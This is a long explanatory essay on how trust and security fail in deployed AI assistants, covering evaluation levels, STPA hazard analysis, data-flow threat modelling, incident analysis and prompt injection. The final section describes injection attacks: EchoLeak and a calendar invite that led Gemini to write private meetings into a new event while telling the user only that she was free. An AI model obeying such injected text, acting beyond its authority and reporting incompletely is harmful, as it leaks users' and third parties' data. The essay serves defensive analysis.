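# How Trust and Security Fail in Deployed AI Assistants: A Sociotechnical Analysis

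## What a deployed AI assistant is made of, and what it means to trust one

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to respond to people and, often, to act for them. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. Many assistants can search a mailbox, open files, arrange meetings and send messages, so a mistake or an attack can do more damage than a wrong answer alone.

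A deployed assistant consists of a model, a scaffold, and the accounts, stored data, settings and people around them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) defines the scaffold as the layer that manages the state of a task, exposes tools to the model and translates its output into actions. Sociotechnical analysis studies how people, organisations, rules and software together produce an outcome. Applying it to assistants involves the claim that trust and security often fail in the relations between these parts, and that a test of the model alone would not detect these failures.

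### One request, from question to action

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff an assistant that reads each employee's email and calendar, searches the firm's shared files and can send messages. This is an ordinary arrangement. The developer is the software company that trains the model and builds the assistant, though in practice two companies often split this work. The operator is the firm, whose administrator switches the assistant on and decides what it can access and whether it may send messages without asking. The user is an employee. The firm also has clients, whose payroll and tax records are in the shared files, and outside correspondents, who range from the tax office to a salesman nobody at the firm has met. Clients and correspondents are third parties, which means the assistant handles their data or their words but doesn't work for them.

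One morning the employee asks the assistant which records a client, a small bakery, still needs to send the firm for its year-end accounts, and tells it to write to the bakery to request them.

| Step | Who supplies the data | Who grants the access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee types the request | The employee; the developer and the firm add standing instructions | The firm, which gave her an account | Nobody yet; the text goes to the model on the developer's servers |
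| The assistant searches her email and calendar | The bakery, her colleagues and anyone else who has written to her | The firm, through its settings | Nobody at the firm; the findings go to the model |
| The assistant searches the shared files | Colleagues who saved the files, and clients whose records are in them | The firm, through file permissions it may have set years ago | Nobody at the firm; the findings go to the model |
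| The assistant answers and drafts a message | The model, from everything above | No new permission | The employee |
| The assistant sends the message | The model, with the employee's corrections | The firm, which allows sending, and the employee, who approves | The bakery and anyone copied in |

The employee sees only an answer and a draft. To produce them, the model received her request together with the text of a dozen emails and spreadsheets, some from people with no role in the firm. Mixing these sources makes prompt injection possible, where the assistant treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

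The trace also shows that what the assistant can technically do differs from authority, which is what a party is entitled to have the assistant do. The employee is allowed to open another client's payroll file, so the assistant can open it too, but nobody has authorised it to quote that file to the bakery.

Settings can change these boundaries. Asböck (2026) reported in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that compliance administrators can now stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails in its answers. The restriction is off by default. Two firms with the same product and model can therefore differ on whether the salesman's email counts as a source.

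### Testing the model and testing the system

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reserves "AI model" for components considered independently of deployment, and "AI system" for a model within an application context. Tests of the two differ in what the tester holds fixed. In a model-level evaluation, the tester gives every model the same chosen inputs, outside any deployment, and compares the responses. In a system-level evaluation, the tester fixes the assembled assistant (its model, scaffold, tools, permissions and data) and varies the tasks it meets, with or without real users.

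Developers have decent reasons to prefer model-level tests. One test can inform thousands of deployments, and a developer can run it before any of them exist. A system-level result describes one configuration and may no longer hold after the administrator changes a setting. But model-level results may not carry over to deployed systems. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that one can infer from the bare model's answers how an agent (a model acting through a scaffold) will behave. The paper calls this assumption strong and unsubstantiated, but it also says that its own arguments and evidence against it are preliminary and that the question remains open.

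*Agent Evaluation Reliability* compared rankings of the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds, and found that changing the scaffold can change the conclusions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models in a single environment at three levels of scaffolding and got a different result at each. Under the production scaffold, which automates everything, there were no differences between models. A second scaffold left the model one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. No model chose to skip in 120 episodes, and coverage was about 0.83 for every model because a flaw in the mock environment capped it. With the scaffold removed, the models did differ, but the benchmark's own judge produced scores with a spread of only 0.425, when the true spread was 1.000.

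These experiments measured task performance, so they cannot show whether assistants leak more or less than their models' scores would suggest. They do establish that a score for an assembled product can reveal almost nothing about the model inside it, which makes it hard to reason from one to the other.

The standard for success changes as well. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes whether an output is correct from whether a system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. For example, the assistant could write an entirely accurate email but send it to the wrong bakery.

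### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework from Google DeepMind, builds on long-standing research that brought human and social factors into the evaluation of AI systems. It also draws on safety engineering. Engineers once judged a whole system's safety by checking each component for ways it might fail and combining the results. That worked for hazardous materials in constrained settings, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because harm can come from a combination of parts.

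The framework has three layers, each adding context. The capability layer covers the technical side, including training data, filters and, above all, outputs. The human interaction layer covers how the system affects its users, including whom it works well for and whether people rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who is using the system and how clearly the product marks synthetic content. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. At the accountancy firm, the three questions might be how often the model misstates a filing deadline, whether a junior employee checks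 it in a busy week, and what happens to tax filings when hundreds of firms rely on the same model and it repeats the same error.

Testers can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence. The layers don't correspond exactly to model-level and system-level evaluation. An automated test of the firm's assistant, using a fake mailbox and no human participants, covers much more than the bare model but doesn't reach the human interaction layer, which Weidinger and colleagues say always requires human participants. This middle ground matters for security because a good deal can go wrong there before the user does anything.

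Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations up to October 2023 and found few at the second and third layers. Three-quarters of all the evaluations they found dealt with text output. That count is now old, but *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) still describes many evaluations as purely or primarily technical. As a practical response, *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that an organisation write down the setting before testing anything: which workflows would change, which roles the system affects and how accountability currently works.

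Safety engineers argue that an AI system's safety depends on where it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" and work on a product in its place of use "downstream". The same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours of use, whereas tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, report success rates in the tens of per cent. Whether such rates are disastrous depends on the use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineering has no ready solution either, because general-purpose models exceed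 what its established methods can assess.

### Trust, trustworthiness and security

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves it. The two often don't match, and *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of assistants on this difference. Trust can be limited to particular tasks, so the employee may trust the assistant to find a file but not to word a letter to the tax office. The paper also distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a prediction from past performance, and from confidence, which rests on outside rules and guarantees. A patient who knows nothing about a particular doctor's motives can still have confidence in a licensed hospital.

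Some philosophers reply that trusting a machine is a category error, because a machine has no motives or commitments and so cannot betray anyone. Manzini and colleagues grant that assistants lack both. But people can trust a machine by trusting those who built it, and many feel that they trust an assistant even when they know it is a machine. Assistants are also too opaque and autonomous for people to rely on prediction alone. Even if this is not called trust, the employee still has to decide whether to let the assistant send the email.

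Reliability is also distinct from security. A reliable assistant behaves predictably in ordinary use, while a secure one keeps its protections when someone is trying to defeat them. An assistant that handles ten thousand routine emails correctly is reliable, but it isn't secure if a thief's email can get it to hand over the payroll. An assistant can also be secure but unreliable if it protects confidential information but keeps getting deadlines wrong.

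Security specialists divide their aims into confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (the data stays correct and nobody tampers with it) and availability (the data is there when needed). *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier on Security, December 2025), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, identifies integrity as the neglected aim. An attacker can read a person's data or change it, and a changed record may mislead an assistant for as long as it remains. Schneier's larger complaint is that personal assistants depend on trust in systems that nobody has made trustworthy. The essay presents no measurements to support its argument, and Schneier works for a company developing the kind of separate personal data store he recommends.

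Manzini and colleagues note that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer, and can be wrong about either one's competence or its alignment with their interests. This gives the user four judgements to make. An employee, for example, has to judge whether the assistant can find the right spreadsheet, whether it pursues what she actually wants, whether the developer is able to build a product that respects a confidentiality rule, and whether the developer's commercial aims fit with hers. Even a highly competent assistant could come from a developer whose aims conflict with the user's. In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant seems to choose holidays to suit the user, but its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

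Users can hardly settle these questions by chatting with the product, so Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels. Assistant design covers safeguards and testing, including studies of how people use the product. Organisational practices include published commitments, internal testers who are independent of the product team, and monitoring after release. Third-party governance means regulators, auditors and routes to redress, which are necessary because developers have commercial reasons to judge themselves favourably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype for the third level, in which developers explain their real-world metrics, deployers say who benefits and who suffers, and leaders say who is accountable for monitoring.

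At the accountancy firm, people have to trust more than the assistant and its developer. The employee also has to trust her employer's settings, and the bakery, which never chose the assistant, has to trust the firm. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the split between assistant and developer is reductive, because many companies may stand between a model and a user. Their paper is theoretical and involved no experiments.

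### Trust misplaced, and distrust well placed

In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had been processing emails with confidentiality labels in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, Microsoft's servers had applied the exclusions for labelled emails incorrectly. Customers had not misconfigured anything. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. But the firms' rules did not authorise the assistant to process the emails, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argued that the user's clearance was never the issue.

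Firms that relied on those rules misplaced their trust. In Manzini's terms, the developer's competence failed, and nothing suggests that its interests were at fault. It is harder to say whether the firms were unreasonable. A firm that had set an explicit blocking rule had good reason to expect it to work, but one that relied on labels alone had less excuse. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, warned that content excluded in some Office apps remained available to Copilot elsewhere, including in Copilot Chat.

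Computing reported that in the same week the European Parliament's IT department temporarily disabled AI features on lawmakers' official devices. According to CX Today, the reason was concern that the tools could upload confidential correspondence to the cloud. This distrust looks warranted even without a proven leak, because the correspondence was sensitive, the decision was reversible, and the Copilot fault was a separate reason to doubt that a vendor's controls always work as described.

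### Could a test of the model alone have shown it?

That question is worth putting to any failure of an assistant, and it has three possible answers.

Testing the model cannot expose a failure in which the model did nothing wrong. The Copilot label failure appears to be an example. According to Microsoft, the servers passed the model text that they should have withheld, and the model summarised it, as it was designed to do. No questions put to the model would have exposed the fault, but an ordinary software test with one labelled email in the Drafts folder might have.

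Testing the model alone could have revealed a fault that appears in its responses to plain inputs, whether or not anyone ran the test. Examples from Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer include factual errors and worse performance in some languages. If the model gives the wrong filing deadline whenever anyone asks, the developer can discover that without seeing how an accountancy firm uses it.

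Some failures fall in between, because a test would reveal them only if it reproduced the setting. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a plausible case. Fortune (2025) reported that it could have exposed emails, spreadsheets and chats, although Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. A model without access to such private data cannot expose it. This answer is also the easiest to abuse, because a tester who adds enough of the setting can claim to have reproduced almost any failure. Anyone who gives this answer should therefore list the data, permissions and people that the test would have had to include.

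## How to analyse the relations between people, organisations and software

Safety engineers have methods for working out in advance how the data, permissions and people around an assistant could combine to cause harm, which a list of them wouldn't show. One of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats people, organisations and software alike. It is based on an accident model that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry. Its use on the most advanced AI systems is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

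### Accidents in which nothing broke

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions required for the older approach of checking components one by one to work. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and not affect one another through feedback loops, and it must be possible to study their interactions two at a time. Many electromechanical machines come close enough to meeting these conditions, but software often doesn't, because it can do exactly what its developers intended and still do the wrong thing for the surrounding system.

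The Mars Polar Lander is their clearest example. The software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the spacecraft's legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals, which was normal for such sensitive sensors, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The spacecraft crashed even though the sensors and the software both worked as designed.

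Leveson's model treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its current picture of that state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses this loop to explain the lander's crash. A false touchdown signal made the computer's process model wrong, which led the computer to disable the thrusters. The model also covers ordinary failures, because a broken part can disrupt the loop.

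Anyone who predicts an assistant's safety from tests of the model alone relies on one of the assumptions above, that a component behaves the same on its own as it does within the whole system.

### Losses, hazards and who controls what

STPA starts with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, which can include deaths, leaked information or a damaged reputation. The accountancy firm example needs only one loss, which is that an unauthorised person learns a client's confidential data.

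A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to the loss under the worst outside conditions. Here, the hazard is a client's data sitting in the mailbox of someone who isn't entitled to it. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers can control only some of what happens. A nuclear plant's engineers can prevent a radioactive release, but they can't choose the wind direction. Similarly, the firm can affect whether the bakery's owner receives an attachment, but it can't decide whether she opens it.

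The hazard shouldn't mention a cause. If the analysts wrote "the model attaches the wrong file", they would focus on the model and might overlook other causes. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that client data must reach only people entitled to it. A second constraint is that if the data reaches anyone else, the firm must find out and limit the damage.

Next, the analysts model the control structure. Suppose that it looks like this at the firm:

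| Controller | What it can do | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ship the software, its default settings and its updates | Detailed logs on its own servers; support requests |
| Firm's administrator | Choose which files the assistant may search and whether it may send messages | A monthly count of messages sent |
| Employee | Make requests; approve, edit or cancel drafts | The draft's text, its recipients and the names of attachments |
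| Assistant | Search mail and files; draft and send messages | Search results; a notice if a message bounces |

The table shows who has authority over what, but Leveson and Thomas warn that those with authority may not be obeyed. They also say that just drawing the structure can expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. The administrator is such a controller, because his settings affect every employee and client but he learns almost nothing about what those settings do.

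### Four ways for a message to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, again assuming the worst outside conditions. The context is essential because sending messages is part of the assistant's job and is unsafe only in some situations. Leveson and Thomas identify four types of unsafe control action, and the table applies them to the action "send message".

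| Type | Unsafe control action | How it leads to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant doesn't send an approved request to delete a file that went to the wrong person | The file stays in the wrong mailbox, and the employee thinks she has dealt with it |
| Provided | The assistant sends the bakery a message with another client's payroll attached | The bakery holds data it has no right to see |
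| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant sends a message before the employee has finished checking the attachments | She finds the wrong file after it has left |
| | The assistant sends a delayed message after the bakery's bookkeeper has left | Someone else now reads her mailbox |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant keeps sending weekly lists of missing records to the bakery's former owner after she has sold the business | She goes on receiving the new owner's business information |
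| | The assistant stops chasing the recipient of a misdirected file before he confirms that he has deleted it | The file may still be in his mailbox |

Leveson and Thomas apply the last type only to actions that have a duration. A single email has no duration, so the table treats a series of reminders as one continuing action. An analyst who looked only at single emails would mark this type as not applicable.

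The employee's approval doesn't remove any of these entries, because STPA is a worst-case method and an existing safeguard might fail. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but that guarantee doesn't extend to contexts. If nobody at the firm thinks about what happens when a client sells its business, the former owner won't appear in the table.

### One message traced to its causes

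The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help newcomers, who can get stuck at this step, and to help reviewers find gaps.

The message with another client's payroll attached begins when the employee asks which records the bakery still needs to send. In the shared files, the assistant finds a colleague's spreadsheet of missing year-end documents. The bakery's list is on the front sheet, and a restaurant's payroll is on the sheet behind it. The assistant drafts a polite request and attaches the whole file. The employee reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and approves it.

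The operator's defaults made this possible. The product came with search set to cover anything the employee could open, and the administrator left it that way without ever deciding that the assistant should search every client's files. The employee's broad access had done little harm before, because she opened only the files she needed, but the assistant searches everything she can open every time.

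The firm relied on the employee's approval to catch mistakes, but she lacked the feedback to catch them. The approval screen showed the attachment's name but not whose data it contained, so approving the message was reasonable given what she could see. The lander's computer was in much the same position when it cut the engines.

The administrator might have changed the setting if he had known about earlier near misses. Two of the employee's colleagues had noticed similar drafts the month before and deleted them. The developer's servers logged the deletions and the files the assistant had opened, but the administrator couldn't see those logs. He saw only that staff were sending many messages, which suggested that all was well.

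The search returned a relevant file, the permissions worked as configured and the mail system delivered the message, so no component failed. Loss scenarios also include cases where a controller gives a safe command but something goes wrong afterwards. For example, the assistant might address a message correctly, but the mail system could expand a group address that still includes one of the bakery's former suppliers.

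### A constraint and someone to enforce it

The trace leads to a more specific constraint: the assistant must not send one client's data to another unless someone authorised to disclose it has seen whose it is and approved.

The administrator must enforce this constraint on the firm's behalf, because the firm knows which files belong to which client. The employee can't enforce it from her screen, and leaving it to the model would mean trusting the model to work out who owns every row in every spreadsheet. The administrator could, for example, limit each task to a single client's files. The developer has to make that possible by building the setting, showing users where attachments come from and giving the administrator access to the relevant logs.

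Leveson connects responsibility to the controller, authority to its control actions and accountability partly to its feedback. The administrator had the responsibility and some of the authority, but the feedback he received was useless for this purpose. The analysis also suggests a system-level test, in which a tester puts two clients' records in one file and checks what the assembled assistant sends and what the employee sees before she approves it.

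### Following the data

Data-flow threat modelling traces data rather than commands. Analysts draw the places that store data, the programs that handle it and the outside parties that supply or receive it, with an arrow for each movement. They mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties or components with different rights, and consider what an attacker might do at each one. The widely used STRIDE checklist covers posing as someone else, tampering with data, falsely denying an action, exposing information, blocking a service and gaining extra rights.

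At the firm, boundaries lie between outside correspondents and the mailbox, between the firm and the developer's servers, and between the firm and the bakery. An email that claims to come from the bakery and gives a new address crosses the first boundary, and its sender might be a thief. The STPA trace above didn't include a thief because it followed an honest mistake. It could have included one, since Leveson says that STPA covers both deliberate and accidental causes. But in data-flow modelling, the analyst considers the thief from the start, because they have to ask who might be behind every arrow from outside.

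The diagram also shows a copy of the data that the analysis of "send message" left out. Every request carries emails and spreadsheets to the developer's servers, even if the assistant never sends anything.

The method is weaker where data moves between places with the same access rights. The restaurant's payroll and the bakery's list are in one spreadsheet that the same staff can open, so the diagram shows no boundary between them unless the analyst draws one between clients.

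### Judging whether a disclosure is proper

An analyst who finds that data has crossed a boundary must still judge whether it should have. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The analyst describes each flow with five parameters, including the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

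In the table below, the firm writes to the bakery twice. The second time, the assistant replies to everyone in an email thread and attaches the bakery's own wage list.

| Parameter | Request for missing records | Reply with the wage list |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm | The firm |
| Recipient | The bakery's owner | The owner and a shift manager copied into the thread |
| Subject | The bakery | The people who work there |
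| Type of information | Names of missing documents | Each person's pay |
| Transmission principle | The bakery needs this so that the firm can prepare its accounts | The owner supplied it in confidence so that the firm could run the payroll |

The reply satisfies the earlier constraint because the wage list comes from the bakery and returns to it. A simple data-flow diagram wouldn't show the problem either, since it would group the owner and the manager as one outside party, "the bakery". The analyst would find the problem only by asking whose pay is listed and who will read it. If the reply went to the owner alone, it would probably be fine. The firm can now revise its STPA constraint to specify which people at each client may receive which records.

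The five parameters don't supply the norm. Some bakeries may let shift managers see wages, and the firm has to find out whether this is allowed. People may also disagree about the norm, or the usual practice may be unfair to the staff whose pay it reveals.

### After an incident

Suppose the payroll message went out and the restaurant complained. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three classes of causes for such incidents, drawing on investigations of human error in fields such as aviation. The table applies their framework to the firm.

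| Class of cause | What it includes | Possible cause at the firm | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), scaffold | The scaffold attached the file without checking whose data it held | System documentation, change logs, logs from the scaffold |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | The assistant had access to more files than the task needed | The employee's request, the files retrieved, tool permissions |
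| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The assistant overlooked the second sheet, or processed it and attached the file anyway | The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that an investigator can observe in an assistant's behaviour, without assuming it has a human-like mind. They accept that system and contextual factors overlap, and advise investigators to choose whichever class is most useful for finding a remedy.

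The distinctions matter because they lead to different repairs. If the scaffold never passed the second sheet to the model, the developer could change how the scaffold handles spreadsheets. That change wouldn't help if the model had received the payroll and attached it anyway.

To tell these cases apart, the firm would need records that it mostly doesn't hold. It has the sent message and its own settings, while the developer has the logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of both the model and the scaffold for a default period, which they can extend if someone opens an investigation. The paper reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. An accountancy firm might reasonably want that arrangement, because the logs would contain its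 clients' data. But if the restaurant complained after three months, much of the evidence would probably be gone under either policy. Any reasoning traces that survived could also mislead, because they don't always reflect how the model reached its output.

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described in the previous section, shows how little outsiders can determine without such records. From public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could establish that an email carried hidden instructions and that the scaffold stopped neither the instructions nor the resulting disclosure. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's request or had recognised the difference and complied anyway.

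The framework concentrates on the assistant, so it has no separate class for an employee who approves a bad draft or an administrator who keeps a bad default. An investigator could record both as context, but explaining them takes a method that treats people as controllers too. Leveson's accident model has a companion method for this, called CAST. She describes its use on the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, where operators increased the heat when it was already too high. They hadn't been told how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. The analysis also covers managers who assigned operators who lacked the required qualifications, and government inspectors who mainly checked paperwork. An investigator using CAST at the accountancy firm would ask why approving the message had seemed sensible to the employee.

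### The cost

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They count four types of unsafe action for each control action, and four types of scenario for each unsafe action. By this arithmetic, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 per action, although the paper describes the potential growth as exponential. At 15 minutes each, 320 scenarios would still take one person 80 hours. The total could also be higher, because one type can produce several entries, as it did in the firm's table.

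Software companies are reluctant to do this. Hong, Timperley and Kästner argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) that hazard analysis takes too long for teams that release new versions frequently, and that many developers lack the expertise to do it well. The firm would also have to revise its analysis whenever the developer changed a default or the administrator connected another data source.

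Leveson is more optimistic, citing a comparison at a fertiliser plant in which the STPA team had less than half the people and less than half the time of a team using HAZOP, an established method in the process industry. But Leveson is STPA's principal advocate, and she acknowledges that more cost comparisons are needed. The comparison is also less relevant to an ordinary software team, whose realistic alternative to STPA is often no hazard analysis.

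### The analyst's boundary

Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so the analyst has to decide what belongs in it. They recommend including the parts that the system's designers can control to some degree. This advice is hard to apply to a deployed assistant, because no single organisation designs the whole system.

The developer might draw the boundary around its software and treat the firm's file permissions as part of the environment. The firm might include its permissions and staff but assume that the developer's servers work. Both analyses could be careful and still miss a failure that depends on both parts of the system. For example, both could overlook logs that the administrator can't see, because the developer may regard them as internal and the firm may not know that they exist. Similarly, the Copilot label fault arose on Microsoft's side, so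 a customer that had drawn its boundary around its own settings would have had little reason to look for it.

The choice of stakeholders has a similar effect. If only the firm's partners list the losses, they may think of lost clients and fines and forget the bakers whose wages are in the files. Hong and colleagues deliberately considered a wider range of stakeholders when they analysed a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends outdoor trails. With help from a language model, they identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses, and listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They say they wouldn't have anticipated one of these hazards, that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

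They merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, which is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas suggest as manageable. Some of the 50 aren't hazards by the handbook's definition. One is the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing safeguard. A wider boundary makes analysts less likely to leave someone out, but reviewers may then struggle to find the serious hazards in the list.

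### Using language models for the analysis

Language models make the listing very cheap. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to analyse all 145 losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. People still decided which results were relevant.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested the quality of such output, also using GPT-4o. They gave the model the handbook's example of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. The annotators judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

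The result for scenarios looks too generous. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to them. The annotators counted all 22 as useful, although one concerned a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data, which has no bearing on wheel brakes. The five scenarios printed in the paper are also malfunctions, such as a wing breaking or an autopilot failing. Older methods already look for causes like these, and none of the five describes how working parts could combine to cause an accident. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their test was very small and that the handbook may have been in the model's training data. In two earlier studies they cite, about half of the output, or less, was correct.

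In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used newer models and applied STPA to the analysis tool itself. They describe tools that cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Some keep no record of which prompt or model version produced a result, so a reviewer can't trace an error to its source.

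Their own tool addresses part of the problem by creating a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type. The model has to fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. This keeps the model from skipping a cell in the firm's table, but the tool can't supply a controller the model left out earlier. It also wouldn't reveal that a restaurant's payroll sits behind the bakery's list unless someone had included that in the system description.

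Comparing several models' answers can help catch errors, but the comparison can also go wrong. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement between models because they had used different names for the same controllers. Tetteh and colleagues also found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description that the tool reads.

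## How text from outsiders comes to act with the user's authority

Someone who steers an analysis tool by tampering with the description it reads is using prompt injection. A stranger's email can steer an assistant in the same way. At the accountancy firm, the employee's assistant reads emails from the salesman nobody has met. He can't open the firm's files himself, but his email may be able to direct the assistant, which can open them.

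### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the employee asks which records the bakery still has to send, the scaffold joins the developer's standing instructions, her question and the emails it has found into a single sequence of tokens. The model generates its answer from the whole sequence. The scaffold can add labels showing where each piece came from, but those labels are also tokens in the sequence.

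*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models can't reliably rank instructions by their source. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A program pastes a stranger's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and other institutions, points out that language models have no such separation.

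Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in text labelled as data. This training makes the model more likely to ignore them but can't guarantee that it always will. The position paper cites several studies in which persistent attackers got past such training.

Banning assistants from following any instructions in data would also make them less useful. Suppose the tax office emails directions for submitting a form, and the employee asks the assistant to follow them. The directions come from an outsider, but she has adopted them. The assistant would have to work out which outside instructions she has adopted, even if she were the only person entitled to instruct it.

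Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop every attack either, because false data can do harm even when it contains no instructions. A thief could send an invoice with his own bank details, and the assistant might copy them into a payment form while treating the invoice only as data.

### The confused deputy and three conditions for theft

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. An outsider who does this doesn't have to defeat any access check, because the program is entitled to pass it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doesn't use the term, but he likens a malicious email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach data it couldn't open itself.

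Programmers can often repair a confused deputy by making it check who asked for each action and what that party is allowed to do. This is much harder with an assistant, because its input is a single stream of tokens that doesn't clearly show who asked.

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and attributed every attack they described on assistants' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is a party whose instructions count, so the name fits the same diagnosis. But Chu was the only person who classified the papers, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed.

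According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through a confused deputy only if three conditions hold: the assistant can read private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. The accountancy firm's assistant meets all three, since it searches client files, reads strangers' emails and sends messages. If the firm removed any one of these capabilities, a stranger's email could no longer make the assistant hand over the payroll.

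The conditions apply only to data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still delete a record or change a filing deadline because of text in an email, or unlock a door if it controlled one.

The third condition is also hard to check, because data can leave in so many ways. Willison's examples include loading an image and offering the user a link. The security firm Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any field, log or file an assistant can write to might carry data out.

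### An invitation that Gemini followed

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that leaked data through a calendar. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report at length.

The researchers began by sending the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. Calendars accept invitations from outsiders so that users can arrange meetings with them. The sender is entitled to propose a meeting but has no authority over the recipient's assistant.

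The user then asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she was free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini had to read the relevant events, including her private meetings and the researchers' invitation. The invitation's description, written by outsiders, was then in the same stream of text as her question.

Next, Gemini followed the instructions in the description. It summarised her meetings for the day, created a new event and wrote the summary into it. Gemini was able to create events, but she had asked only for information and had given it no authority to write anything. It then told her that the slot was free, so she had no reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

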